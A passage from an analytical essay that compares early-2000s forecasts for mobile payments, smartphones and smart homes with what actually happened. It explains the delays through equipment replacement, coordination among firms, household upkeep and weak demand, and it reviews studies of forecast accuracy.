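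India instead built a public system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which banks and the central bank launched in 2016. It moves money from one bank account to another within seconds. A customer can use any participating app, scan the shop's code and approve the payment with a PIN. Shops pay no fee on most of these payments. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the system, counted more than 20 billion payments in August 2025. That is about 14 per resident, including children, which is close to the monthly average of 15 mobile payments per American adult in 2024. A large minority of UPI payments are between individuals.

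The NFC forecasts were far too high for the years they covered, and they were based on a technology that China and India, the two most populous countries, largely did without. A forecaster who predicted in 2008 that most people in Chinese cities would soon pay by phone would have been right, but probably wrong about the technology they would use.

### Was it "at least a decade"?

In 2001 Michelle de Lussanet of Forrester said that mobile payment was "at least a decade" from reaching 10% of European retailers' transaction value, a level the retailers expected within three years. Her claim can now be tested in several ways:

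- In euro area shops, mobile payments reached 9% of transactions in 2025 and 2026. The retailers were predicting value, and the share by value may be a little higher, so shops may have only just reached 10%, about 25 years after her forecast.
- For shops and online purchases together, Forrester's later research put mobile payments at 3% of retail payments in seven countries in 2016 and expected them to nearly triple in value by 2021. Continuing that growth gives 10% in about 2022 or 2023.
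- American consumers used phones for 11% of in-person purchases in October 2024. De Lussanet was not forecasting for the United States, but the date is similar.

Retailers that sold only online must have reached 10% sooner, though probably not by 2011, when few Europeans were shopping on phones. De Lussanet's forecast of "at least a decade" was right under every interpretation, in most cases with about a decade or more to spare. She deserves somewhat less credit than this suggests, because her forecast had no upper limit and would have been right even if nobody had ever paid by phone. The retailers, who had named a date, were wrong by about 20 years.

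### How many homes are smart?

Parks Associates has the best long series on smart home ownership in the United States. Ragusa, in *Research Shows Continued Growth In Smart Home Market*, reported the firm's estimates that 19% of broadband households owned a smart home device at the end of 2015 and about 26% a year later. Parks Associates found that 49% of internet households owned at least one "core" device at the end of 2025, up four points in a year. The firm now tracks sixteen core categories, including door locks, thermostats, lights and video doorbells.

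After the jump of seven points in 2016, ownership grew by less than three points a year on average. Some of that growth may come from adding new kinds of product to the list, which makes it easier for a household to count as an owner. ABI had expected an "inflection point" in 2010, and others had expected one earlier, but in these figures growth since 2016 has been slow and fairly steady.

In 2026, Parks Associates' *The Intelligent Home* reported that half of internet households had a smart home device, smart speaker or smart display. The true share must be higher, because Parks also found that more than half own a smart speaker or display. Whether to include smart speakers is debatable, because they answer spoken requests but many people use them mainly for music.

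Official surveys in Europe count people instead of households and ask what they have used recently. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) covers the European Union, and the Central Statistics Office's *Smart Technology 2024* (2024) shows more recent growth in Ireland.

| Who | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US internet households, end of 2025 | At least one core smart home device | 49% |
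| US internet households, 2026 | A smart speaker or display | Over 50% |
| EU residents aged 16 to 74, 2024 | Any internet-connected device, including televisions and watches | 70% |
| The same | An internet-connected television | 58% |
| The same | A home audio system or smart speaker | 19% |
| The same | Home energy management | 14% |
| The same | A smart appliance | 13% |
| The same | Home security | 12% |
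| Irish internet users aged 16 and over, 2024 | Home security | 30% |
| The same | Home energy management | 28% |
| The same | A smart appliance | 15% |

Although 70% of Europeans live with connected devices, far fewer use the kind the forecasters of the 2000s meant, which control heating, locks, lights and appliances. Eurostat groups these into three categories, and no more than 14% of Europeans use devices in any one of them. Many people use more than one category, so the share using at least one is between 14% and 39%. Europeans aged 35 to 44 were the most likely to use these devices, with 19% using energy management.

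The Irish energy figure includes smart meters, which a household can have without choosing one, so home security is better evidence of demand. Its use in Ireland rose from 17% of internet users in 2022 to 30% in 2024, while the use of virtual assistants such as Alexa stayed at 41%. In the United States, too, cameras are spreading fastest. Ownership of video doorbells rose by seven percentage points in 2025 and ownership of smart cameras by six. The share of households with any core device rose by only four points, so many of the buyers must already have owned a core device.

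Parks counts 26 million American households with six or more devices and 20 million with one or two. Its most heavily equipped group starts at ten devices, compared with the 100 chips per house that Kirsten West expected in 2004. A household with a video doorbell and a robot vacuum cleaner counts as a smart home in these surveys, even if the two devices don't communicate with each other.

### What replaced the hub

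Stand-alone hubs, which forecasters had expected to sell by the million, were in only 5% of US internet households in 2025, the same as in 2023 and 2024, according to Parks Associates' *19% of Smart Home Device Owners Pay for Subscription Service* (2026). They are much more common in homes with many devices. Elsewhere, other equipment has taken over the hub's work:

| What the hub was supposed to do | What usually does it now |
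|---|---|
| Connect devices to the internet | The household's Wi-Fi router |
| Show the controls | An app on the phone |
| Store schedules and rules | A company's servers |
| Communicate with low-power radios | A smart speaker, display or security system with the radio built in |

When someone on a train uses a phone app to turn on the heating at home, the app sends the request over the mobile network to the thermostat maker's servers, which pass it through the home's router to the thermostat. The buyer needed no hub or installer because the phone, the router and the internet connection were already there. But the owner may lose remote control of the thermostat if the connection fails or the maker closes the service. Makers can also change the terms. In 2025, Chamberlain, which sells garage door openers, blocked other companies' smart home systems from working with its products.

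Smart speakers came closest to the old idea of a central control point. Some of Amazon's can control ZigBee devices directly. More than a third of American households that use a control platform say their main one is Alexa or Ring, Amazon's two brands. But Parks found that as people buy more devices, they add new ways of controlling their homes and keep using separate apps for some of them. People now control their homes remotely, as forecast, but rarely from a single control panel.

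Matter, a common standard released in 2022, is meant to solve this problem. It comes from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, formerly the ZigBee Alliance, and Amazon, Apple, Google and Samsung support it. A Matter device uses Wi-Fi, a network cable or Thread, a mesh network that runs on the same kind of radio as ZigBee. The owner scans a code on the device with a phone app, which checks that the device is genuine and adds it to the home's network. The owner can then add the device to another company's system, so that both an Amazon speaker and an Apple phone can control the same lamp. Commands can travel within the home without passing through a distant server.

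The experts behind the European scenarios of 2001 thought such standards had to exist by about 2003 or 2004, so Matter came about 18 years late. It did not support cameras, the fastest-growing product, until 2025. IKEA has since brought out 21 compatible products, and TP-Link has added Matter to some existing devices through software updates. But many devices already in homes will never support it, and Parks expects it to be years before owners can control everything from one place.

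Monthly fees for smart homes have only partly caught on. Parks found that 53% of smart device owners pay no subscription. Home security is the most common paid service, at 37% of owners, while 16% pay for a premium AI voice assistant. Of the new services Parks tested, more capable assistants and automation were the hardest to charge extra for. People were more willing to pay for protection against hackers or warnings that something was about to break.

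### How late the forecasts were

The table gives the lag for eight forecasts.

| Forecast | Level | Year forecast | Year reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, 2006 | 231 million smartphones shipped a year | 2010 | 2010 | About half a year early |
| ABI, February 2006 | 123 million smartphones shipped a year | 2006 | 2007 | 1 year |
| Internet experts, 2008 | Phone is the main internet connection for most of the world's people | 2020 | About 2021 or 2022 | 1 to 2 years |
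| ABI, August 2004 | 80 million ZigBee devices shipped a year | 2006 | 2012 | 6 years |
| Celent, January 2001 | $50 billion of mobile payments worldwide | 2004 | About 2010 | About 6 years |
| Forrester, 2001 | €26 billion of mobile payments in Europe | 2005 | About 2014 | About 9 years |
| ABI, early 2004 | Almost 20 million home gateways sold a year | 2008 | Not yet by 2025 | At least 17 years |
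| European retailers, 2001 | Mobile payment is 10% of transaction value in shops | 2004 | About 2026, or not yet | At least about 22 years |

The date for Celent is based on an assumption of even growth between Arthur D. Little's estimate of $28.9 billion for 2008 and Gartner's $163.1 billion for 2012. The two firms used different definitions, so the date could be wrong by a year or two.

The gateway result assumes that ABI meant the United States and that only stand-alone hubs count as gateways. Five percent of American internet households is about 6 million homes, so annual sales must be far below 20 million. If every smart speaker also counts, the lag falls to about ten years, because Americans began buying speakers at that rate around 2017.

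ABI's ZigBee forecast was too high by much more than Celent's mobile payment forecast, but chip sales grew faster than mobile payments, so both forecasts came true about six years late. Home automation lagged much longer, because few of the chips were used for it.

The table omits South Korea's 10 million digital homes because they were a target rather than a forecast. It also omits the forecast of organiser sales because that market disappeared, so there is no lag to report.

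## Why the phone came quickly and the other two slowly

IDC's smartphone forecast for 2010 came true about half a year early, while major forecasts for mobile payments and home automation were six to more than twenty years late. Poor technology explains only part of the gap, because by 2005 people in Japan could pay by phone and Americans could buy wireless light switches. Four frictions, which slow the spread of a product even when it works, explain more of it: people take time to replace old equipment, several companies may have to act together, someone has to keep the system running, and buyers may not have much need for the product.

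### Houses outlast phones

New features usually reach people when they replace something. Suppose that half of all new units have a certain feature, and that owners replace the same number of units each year, oldest first. If each unit lasts L years, the share of all units with the feature after t years is

share = 0.5 × t / L

until t reaches L, when the share levels off at half.

| Owners replace the item every | Share with the feature after 5 years | Years until half have it |
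|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 2 |
| 10 years | 25% | 10 |
| 20 years | 12.5% | 20 |

The order in which units are replaced makes little difference. If they wear out at random, the shares after five years are 46% for a two-year life and 11% for a twenty-year life.

In the 2000s many people replaced their phones about every two years, and the new phone came with a camera and a music player even if they didn't want them. A boiler, a door lock or the wiring behind a light switch can last for decades, so a household that wanted to automate them often had to remove something that still worked. Televisions fall in between, and by the 2020s it was hard to buy one that did not connect to the internet. This helps to explain why 58% of Europeans used a connected television in 2024 and only 14% used connected energy management.

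Contactless cards also had an advantage over phones because banks replace cards every few years when they expire. Most customers therefore received a contactless card without choosing it.

Many builders offered to put the technology into new houses. Communications of the ACM reported a trade association survey in which 84% of American home builders offered structured wiring, a set of data and television cables that run to one central point. But buyers did not have to take it, and new houses add only about 1% to the number of American homes in a typical year. Even if every new house had the wiring, it would reach only about one home in ten after a decade.

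Old equipment caused trouble in a nine-month trial in Loughborough, England. *Learning to live in a smart home* (Hargreaves, Wilson and Hauxwell-Baldwin, 2017) studied ten households that tried three smart home systems. One system, which controlled heating and hot water from a phone, did not work with some boilers, so only eight homes could have it. Another used smart plugs to switch appliances on remotely, but some appliances went into standby instead of turning on when the power returned.

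However, many smart products don't replace anything that lasts for decades. A household can plug in a speaker or put a camera on a shelf in an afternoon, and companies chose mesh radios partly because they suited existing houses. Slow replacement can explain why smart locks and heating controls spread slowly, but not why so few people bought these add-ons. It explains even less about mobile payments after 2013, when manufacturers shipped hundreds of millions of phones a year with an NFC chip but few owners used it to pay.

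### A tap needed many firms at once

A customer can pay by tapping only if both the phone and the till have the equipment. If 20% of phones and 10% of tills have it, and the two are independent, customers can pay this way for 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of purchases. The share could be higher, because people with new phones may also use more modern shops, but it could not exceed 10% even if they made every purchase at the equipped tills.

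The product also quadruples each time both shares double, from 2% to 8% and then to 32%. A forecaster who expects phones and tills to spread together will therefore expect a long period of little growth followed by a sudden take-off, but there is no take-off if only the phones spread. Juniper's 2008 forecast for 2013 was nearly right about the share of phones with NFC but about 16 times too high for NFC payments.

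The same arithmetic applies to a list of conditions. If a service depends on four conditions, each with a 70% chance of being met, the chance that all four are met is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. A forecaster who checks them one at a time will find each likely and may not notice that all four together are unlikely. This again assumes that the conditions are independent. If one company can bring about all four, the chance may be close to 70%.

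Economists call a market like this two-sided. *The new normal* (2015), an article on cooperation in mobile payments, describes most payment services as competing in such markets, where a company has to match payers with payees. Each side gains when the other grows, so the service needs a critical mass of both. Dahlberg, Bouwman and colleagues (2015), in *M-Payment*, suggested ways to start building that critical mass, such as giving shops free terminals or charging one side less than the cost of serving it.

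Somebody has to pay for the free terminals, and the companies involved could not agree who would control the business. In *The Market That Never Was* (2010), Ozcan and Santos followed the negotiations over NFC payment from 2006. They listed eight kinds of participant: phone makers, mobile operators, banks and card companies, shops, and the suppliers of chips, terminals, account software and security software. If each had a 90% chance of taking part, the chance of getting all eight would be 43%.

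The longest dispute was about where to put the secure chip. The operator would control it if it was on the SIM card, but a bank could deal directly with the phone maker if it was elsewhere in the phone. Ozcan told Piesing, who wrote about her research for Warwick Business School, that putting it on the SIM card would have made operators "kings of the new service". In February 2007 the operators' association recommended a separate chip under the SIM card's control. Many banks took this as a sign that the operators would never compromise.

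Banks and operators also disagreed about security. Banks wanted a higher level of certification than SIM cards had, and operators resisted. Both liked the idea of having a neutral company manage the service, but they argued over which company it should be. The argument was still going on when Ozcan and Santos finished collecting data for their first paper at the end of 2009.

Meanwhile, other companies waited. Ozcan wrote in *Why it took 15 years for Apple Pay to roll out* (The Conversation) that Nokia announced a phone built to the operators' design in April 2009 and shelved it unsold the following February. Shops still did not buy readers, which gave banks and operators less reason to reach an agreement. The later journal version of *The Market That Never Was* describes this as a vicious cycle of postponed investment that began with a weak compromise. Banks issued contactless cards instead,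 and operators offered payment by text message, because each could do so without the other's permission.

Ozcan's evidence for the disputes is strong. She and Santos held 65 interviews with 40 people on three continents while the talks were under way, so they did not have to rely on people's memories of a failure. Her claim that customer demand "was never a problem" is weaker, because it rests on pilots in which people who had agreed to try the service said they were satisfied. Birch agreed with her in 2012 that the companies were the obstacle, and found paying with his own NFC phone quick and easy. But he was a payments consultant, and customers can like paying by phone yet see no reason to stop using a card.

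Events after 2014 provide a better test. Apple Pay took the operators out of the arrangement, and shops bought new terminals for other reasons. If demand had been as strong as the pilots suggested, use should have risen quickly. Ten years later, Americans used a mobile device for 11% of in-person purchases. The disputes can therefore explain most of the delay up to 2014, but much less of the slow growth since.

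### Who looks after a smart home?

Edwards and Grinter, researchers at a Xerox laboratory in California, foresaw many of the smart home's difficulties in *At Home with Ubiquitous Computing* (2001). They imagined a couple who come downstairs to listen to the radio and hear nothing, because their neighbours' new wireless speakers have connected to the couple's stereo. Neither household knows where to start looking for the fault, because there is no cable to show what is connected to what. Today's speakers mostly avoid this problem because the owner has to pair them with a source of sound, but pairing is another task for the owner.

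The paper set out seven challenges for designers. Ten years later, *Home Automation in the Wild*, by Brush, Lee and colleagues, reported on visits to 14 households that already had home automation. It identified four barriers to wider adoption: high cost of ownership, inflexibility, poor manageability and difficulty in achieving security. These visits and the Loughborough trial make it possible to check the seven challenges against real homes.

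| Challenge in 2001 | What it meant | What later studies found |
|---|---|---|
| The "accidentally" smart home | Devices arrive one by one in a house that nobody designed for them | Confirmed: Hargreaves and colleagues could not find one system that did everything, so they installed three |
| Impromptu interoperability | Devices should work together without advance planning | Confirmed: the three systems had separate controls, and residents complained that devices did not work together |
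| No systems administrator | Nobody at home has the skill or wish to maintain a network | Confirmed: Brush and colleagues found poor manageability, and Loughborough residents found little help with repairs |
| Designing for domestic use | Several people share the equipment and have their own routines | Confirmed: one couple kept overriding each other's heating settings, argued, and gave up |
| Social implications | A labour-saving device may create new work | Partly confirmed: one man said he now adjusted his heating more often than before |
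| Reliability | People expect household equipment not to crash | Mixed: some residents feared breaking the systems, but breakdowns were not a main complaint |
| Inference from ambiguous signals | The house may misread what people want | Barely tested: only two of the ten households set up automatic rules for their radiators |

The first four of the seven challenges have held up well. The main omission is a separate entry for cost, which Brush and colleagues found to be a barrier. Edwards and Grinter did mention security, but mostly as one of the chores householders would have to do. The participants in both later studies were unusual, because the 14 households had wanted automation enough to buy it and the Loughborough residents had volunteered. Ordinary households would probably have been less patient.

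By the end of the Loughborough trial, three households had got used to the technology, five made limited use of it and were close to abandoning it, and two had rejected it. Most people used fewer functions over time. Even the three households that got used to it mostly set heating schedules and checked their lights, doors or radiators remotely, and ignored the more advanced automation.

Upkeep also grows with the number of devices. If each device needs attention once every five years, a home with ten has two problems a year. Kirsten West's 100-chip house of 2004 would have 20, or about one every two and a half weeks. Often one person deals with them all. *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* describes a technical "guru" in the household, commonly a man, who installs the devices and explains them to people with limited interest.

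A phone avoids most of this. One company designs the camera, the screen and the software to work together, and the owner replaces them all at once. A phone also usually has one user, who doesn't have to negotiate for time on it. Edwards and Grinter described teenagers who did have to negotiate for time on the family's landline or computer, and who arranged that time by texting from their own phones.

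Still, people will put up with a lot of upkeep for something they want. *The Work to Make a Home Network Work* (Grinter, Edwards and colleagues, 2005) found that home computer networks also demanded significant effort. Tens of millions of American households installed one anyway, because they wanted internet access on more than one computer. Some people also pay for help. CE Pro's *Smart Home DIY* reported that 44% of American owners of smart home devices had used a professional, although CE Pro is a magazine for professional installers and had reason to welcome the result. Difficulty mattered so much for smart homes partly because the reward was small. Mennicken, Vermeulen and Huang (2014) concluded from a broad review that living in one had brought "significant complexity while offering limited benefit".

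### What people already had

In 2024 Eurostat asked people in the European Union who had never used an internet-connected device why they had not. Of these, 41% said they had no need for one. Far fewer mentioned cost (9%), privacy (8%), security (7%) or a lack of skills (6%).

These figures are suggestive, but they don't measure demand for home automation directly. The devices included televisions and watches, so someone with a connected television and an ordinary thermostat was not in this group. Need also depends on price. Someone who would accept a free smart thermostat but not pay €200 for one could truthfully give either lack of need or cost as the reason for not having one.

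In field studies, people also saw little need for home automation, even with the equipment in front of them. Salovaara, Bellucci and colleagues (2021), in *Programmable Smart Home Toolkits Should Better Address Households’ Social Needs*, gave families six weeks and a great deal of help. The families still struggled to think of anything they needed to automate, except for some social needs within the household. Several Loughborough residents likewise could not think of a worthwhile use beyond heating. An ordinary light switch is cheap and quick and almost never fails, so a smart one can offer little improvement.

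Payment by phone also faced strong competition from cards. American households owned close to 900 million general payment cards in 2000, or about four for every adult, according to figures in Dahlberg, Bouwman and colleagues' review. A phone that imitated a card gave its owner little benefit, because most people still carried the card in case a shop did not accept phones. A phone with a camera, by contrast, often let its owner leave a separate camera at home.

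Researchers were slow to study this comparison. *Past, present and future of mobile payments research* (Dahlberg, Ondrus and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the academic literature and called comparisons between mobile and traditional payment services "entirely uninvestigated". Most papers dealt with the security of mobile payment or with consumers' views of it. A survey of those views can show that people think paying by phone is useful and easy without showing whether they would rather use the card they already have. Seven years later, *A critical review of mobile payment research* (Dahlberg, Guo and Ondrus, 2015) found that researchers had stayed with the same topics and learned little that was new.

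The usual reply is that people cannot judge whether they need a product until they have tried it. Birch thought asking people about a product that did not yet exist was pointless. Good evidence supports him. Edwards and Grinter cited a study of people who bought mobile phones for emergencies and to coordinate plans but were making social calls within weeks. Telephone companies took decades to start promoting the landline as a way to chat with friends and family.

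This is a good reason to distrust surveys from 2001 about paying by phone, enthusiastic or not, but a weaker reason to dismiss what people said about smart homes in 2024, when the devices had been in shops for years and many people knew an owner. What people buy also fits the explanation based on need. Video doorbells and cameras let people see who is at the door while they are out, and they have recently spread faster than other smart devices in American homes, although they need as much upkeep as many of the others.

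### Japan, China and Kenya

Japan's experience is evidence against the view that disputes between companies were the main cause of slow adoption. NTT DoCoMo was rich and dominant, had a credit card company in its group, and joined Sony in paying to equip shops. Ozcan and Santos treat Japan as a success and say that 60% of DoCoMo's customers were using the service in September 2009. DoCoMo had about 55 million customers, so 60% would be 33 million users, almost twice the 17 million that Ezell's report gave for the whole country. The 60% probably refers to customers whose phones had the chip. DoCoMo had dealt with old equipment and the need for companies to agree, but most people who made contactless payments kept using a plastic card.

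Disputes between operators and banks also don't easily explain what happened in China. Operators in several countries tried to settle these disputes by buying a stake in a bank or card company. SK Telecom took 49% of a South Korean card company in 2009, and China Mobile bought 20% of the Shanghai Pudong Development Bank in 2010. On Ozcan and Santos's account, China Mobile's purchase should have cleared the way for NFC payment in China. Instead, payment by phone took off there through Alipay and WeChat Pay, which belonged to internet companies and needed neither the operators' chips nor card readers.

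In China, mobile payments met a need of sellers at least as much as of buyers. Many small shops and market stalls had no card terminal, and a printed code let them accept electronic payments for the first time. A lack of cards cannot explain how quickly mobile payments spread, because Chinese banks had already issued billions of them.

In Kenya few people had cards, many needed to send money home, and one operator could supply almost everything M-PESA required. Warwick Business School's *Squabbling egos delayed Apple Pay tech for 15 years* quotes a World Bank figure that 80% of the country's mobile phone owners used mobile payment. Piesing reports Ozcan's view that the lack of banking and telecommunications infrastructure helped. Ozcan is persuasive about the banks, but although Kenya lacked landlines, it had Safaricom's mobile network and dealers, and M-PESA depended on both.

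The table compares these cases with the others. It leaves out upkeep, which mattered mainly in the home.

| Case | Equipment to replace | Firms that had to act | Gain over what people had | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and music players in phones | Phones, every two years or so | Few | Large | Fast |
| Tapping a phone, US and Europe, before 2014 | Phones and tills | Many | Small | Very slow |
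| Tapping a phone, US and Europe, since 2014 | Mostly replaced for other reasons | Fewer | Small | Gradual |
| Tapping a phone, Japan | Phones and tills, with subsidies | Few | Small for anyone with a contactless card | Modest |
| Scanning a code, China | Almost none except the phone | Few | Large, especially for small shops | Fast |
| M-PESA, Kenya | A SIM card | Few | Large | Fast |
| Home automation | Long-lasting fixtures, or none for add-ons | Many | Small for most households | Slow |

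How much a product improved on what people already had separates the fast cases from the slow ones better than anything else in the table. Japan had few firms to coordinate and well-equipped phones, yet use was modest. But the size of the improvement is also the easiest entry to adjust in hindsight, because any product that spread quickly can look as if people had badly needed it. With only seven cases and three possible causes, several explanations would fit about equally well.

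### What forecasters could see by 2005

Anyone could have calculated from the start that replacement would be slow. European scenario writers warned in 2001 that the pace of adoption would depend on how quickly people replaced devices and buildings. Edwards and Grinter wrote in the same year that most homes would acquire their technology piece by piece.

Forecasters could also have seen, at least in outline, that it would be hard to get many companies to act. In 2001 Forrester named the lack of collaboration as a barrier to mobile payment. Economists had published the basic theory of two-sided markets by 2003. Simpay collapsed in June 2005, and a year later Dahlberg and colleagues wrote of "numerous tried and failed solutions". The dispute over the SIM card was harder to foresee. The companies had started to discuss the design in 2004, but an outsider could hardly have known that they would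 still be arguing five years later.

Forecasters could also have read about upkeep, but the research came from computer scientists who studied people at home, and market analysts may never have seen it. The 2001 paper was mostly argument, backed by studies of telephones, televisions and washing machines. By 2005 the study of home networks had added direct evidence.

Whether people needed the new products was the hardest thing to judge. Forecasters knew that Americans had plenty of payment cards and that X10 had attracted few buyers in about thirty years, both reasons for caution. But nobody had tested whether people would prefer a phone to a card, and M-PESA, video doorbells and printed payment codes had not yet succeeded. A forecaster in 2005 could reasonably have said that paying by phone would spread slowly where people had good cards. Predicting that it would spread fastest in China,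 through internet companies, would have taken much more luck.

Even people who understood the causes well did not predict the dates well. After Apple Pay launched in the United States, Ozcan told Piesing that there would be a tipping point and that one service might win in as little as two to three years. In the same article, Andrei Charniauski of IDC expected it to take five or six years for customers to be confident that any store would accept any phone. In 2026, about a third of businesses in the euro area still did not report accepting mobile payments.

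## Which kinds of forecaster came closest

Research firms did best when they forecast a market whose sales they were already counting, such as smartphones, and worst when there were hardly any sales to count. The other kinds of forecaster left too few forecasts with dates and figures to rank reliably. The table covers forecasts from 2000 to 2008, plus a sceptical report from 2009 and an expert survey from 2012. Where estimates of an error factor vary, the medians use the lowest, which makes forecasts that were too high look more accurate.

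| Kind of forecaster | Cases | Direction | Size of error | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research firms extending a market they already counted | 9 forecasts, 5 firms | Mostly too high, but too low for smartphones in 2010 | Median error factor 1.2 to 1.5, range 0.76 to at least 6 | Half a year early to about 2 years late; one level never reached |
| Research firms sizing a market that barely existed | 16 forecasts, 8 firms | All too high | Median error factor about 6, range 1.1 to at least 22 | Usually several years late, often 5 or 6 |
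| Sceptical analysts | 3 reports, 1 firm | Right that adoption would be slow, but their own numbers were mostly too high | Probably 1.1 to 1.5 for home networks, at least 10 for mobile payments | About 9 years late for mobile payments |
| Governments | 1 target | Too high | About 3 | Probably 3 years late or more |
| Manufacturers and operators | 5 statements | Too high or too early in three, too low in two | 0.17 to about 2, where anyone can measure it | Up to 15 years late |
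| Expert panels | 3 exercises | About right on phones, too early on homes | Few quantities | 1 to 2 years late on phones, over 15 on much of the home |
| Pundits arguing from a theory | 3 theories | Too low on the iPhone in two, too early on invisible computers in one | No quantities | Over 15 years late on displays in glasses |

Deciding when a market "barely existed" takes some judgement. ZigBee chips are classed as a new market for the forecasts of 2003 to 2005, but as an already counted one for In-Stat's forecast of January 2008, which started from 5 million. The table leaves out Juniper's totals for all mobile payments because the firm kept changing what it included. One of those totals, from 2007, was too low.

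### What could be chance

Of the 16 forecasts of new markets, 11 were more than three times too high, compared with one of the nine forecasts of counted markets. If the kind of market made no difference, a gap this large in this direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the 25 forecasts were independent, but three are ABI's successive forecasts of NFC phones, and four firms were forecasting much the same radio chips. The forecasts cover only about four markets of each kind, so the gap could still be due to chance.

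ABI's own record is more persuasive. In 2004 the firm forecast smartphone sales for 2008 almost exactly but overestimated the number of ZigBee devices for 2006 by a factor of at least 16. Its analysts had several years of smartphone sales to work from and no ZigBee sales. This suggests that accuracy depended more on the market than on the forecaster.

Firms that measured a market's sales could still forecast it badly. eTForecasts had sales figures for pocket organisers, but its forecast was at least six times too high because people bought smartphones instead. IDC had good smartphone figures in 2010, but its forecast for 2014 was less than half the number that makers shipped.

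All three sceptical reports came from Forrester, so they may reflect one firm's habits. Forrester correctly predicted that people would adopt mobile payments slowly, but when it estimated the size of the market, it was no more accurate than the enthusiasts. Sceptics also had an advantage because most new products in this period spread slowly. Someone who doubted all of them would have been right about NFC and home automation without knowing anything about either, but wrong about the iPhone and M-PESA.

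South Korea's plan for 10 million digital homes is a single target, so it is weak evidence about governments in general. Forecasts from manufacturers and operators erred in both directions. Safaricom's original plan for M-PESA was about six times too low, while Simpay's founders expected revenue that never arrived. Many suppliers gave no numbers. In 1999 Adrian King of ICL, a British computer company, described a kitchen where people would scan an egg carton and send a shopping list to the supermarket, according to TechRadar's *Whatever happened to the automated home*. He gave no date or sales figure, so nobody can calculate an error factor for his forecast.

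Expert panels were fairly accurate about phones and less accurate about homes. Elon University reported on a 2012 survey in which 51% of participants expected that by 2020 the connected home would be a model of efficiency and the "Home of the Future" would be closer to reality, while 46% disagreed. The minority was probably nearer the truth, since only 14% of Europeans used connected energy management even in 2024. However, "closer to reality" is so easy to meet that the majority could also claim to have been right.

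The participants' reasons were more useful than the 51% figure from their votes. Most of the detailed written answers described serious obstacles, including the cost of refitting existing houses and the doubtful profits for suppliers. Pew Research Center's *The Future of Smart Systems* (2012) therefore stressed complexity and low public demand, and advised readers not to expect the home of the future.

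The pundits' record looks poor partly because people remember a famous theorist's mistake about the iPhone better than an obscure columnist's success. But an older study also found that expertise helped little. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it.

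### How larger studies scored forecasts

Later studies assessed far more forecasts than survive for smart homes, phones and mobile payments. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) examined about 300 forecasts for the US Department of Defense in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Mullins, one of the team, then applied the same method to forecasts looking ten or more years ahead on technology, population, the economy and other subjects in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018).

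Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, assessed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in a 1967 book as very likely by 2000. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the armies of 2020.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Success rate |
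|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | The event happened close to the forecast date | 38% to 39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | The event happened close to the forecast date | 35% |
| Albright | 100 | Judges rated it, on average, a good prediction that had come true | About 45%; about 80% for computing and communication |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | The technology existed, with part marks for a partial match | 76% |

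Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as close if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. A one-year forecast had to be right to within about four months, while a 30-year forecast could be off by nine years. The 14% success rate for long-range forecasts is therefore worse than it looks, because those forecasts had the widest margins.

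The rule also counts a forecast as failed if the technology arrives too early. A 1980 forecast that a technology would be available in 2000 fails if the technology arrives in 1990. In a 2019 study, Muehlhauser criticised treating every forecast as a guess about a date, because this leads to odd verdicts. Muehlhauser had commissioned Mullins's work but advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it.

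Mullins did not confirm that longer-range forecasts are less accurate. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. Accuracy may fall mostly in the first ten years, or the result may reflect the choice of documents, since Mullins used 16 reports that Open Philanthropy had selected partly for their rigour.

Both studies found that forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on expert opinion. In Mullins's sample, 48% of the trend forecasts succeeded, compared with 16% of the expert forecasts. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the comparison may show only that this report was poor. Fye and colleagues found, more usefully, that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forrester's record on mobile payments doesn't fit this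 pattern, because its analyst correctly said that progress would be slow, while the firm's quantitative model was about nine years early.

Albright asked eight people with scientific and technical experience to rate each forecast from "Bingo", for a remarkable success, to "What?", for a baffling one. A forecast passed if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade. According to Muehlhauser, the judges gave high marks to the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere and low marks to the forecast of human hibernation. Albright suggested that forecasters did well on computing because capability was already rising and costs were falling in 1967. That explanation fits IDC's early success in forecasting smartphones. But mobile payments and ZigBee also used computing and communication, so forecasts in that field could still be wrong.

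Kott and Perconti asked ten senior US Army scientists and engineers whether each technology existed. A technology counted as existing if someone in any technologically advanced country had tested a complete system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. They chose this rule because an army may not buy many units of a weapon until it needs them. The average score was 0.87 for technologies that mainly gather or process information and 0.65 for those with physical effects, such as guns and vehicles.

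They also reported two more generous totals. Counting forecasts that were at least half right gave 81%, and counting those that pointed to a promising research direction gave 89%. Both researchers worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, which had an interest in showing that long-range forecasts can guide research spending. They acknowledged that they did not count technologies that appeared without anyone having forecast them, which is an important gap.

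These success rates measure different things, so a rate of 76% does not mean that military forecasters were twice as good as the forecasters in Fye's sample. Among the eight phone, payment and home forecasts with known lags, the number of successes also depends on the test. All eight would pass a test of whether the product existed by the forecast date. Three or four were within a factor of two of the actual quantity. Only two, IDC's smartphone forecast and the internet experts' forecast for 2020, were close enough to the right date to meet Fye and colleagues' standard.

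Few of these forecasters gave probabilities. Kahn and Wiener came closest to doing so when they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the claims that their 100 innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser thinks they probably meant that at least 90 of the 100 would happen by 2000, though the wording allows a weaker reading. If so, they were greatly overconfident.

### Deriving an error range from past data

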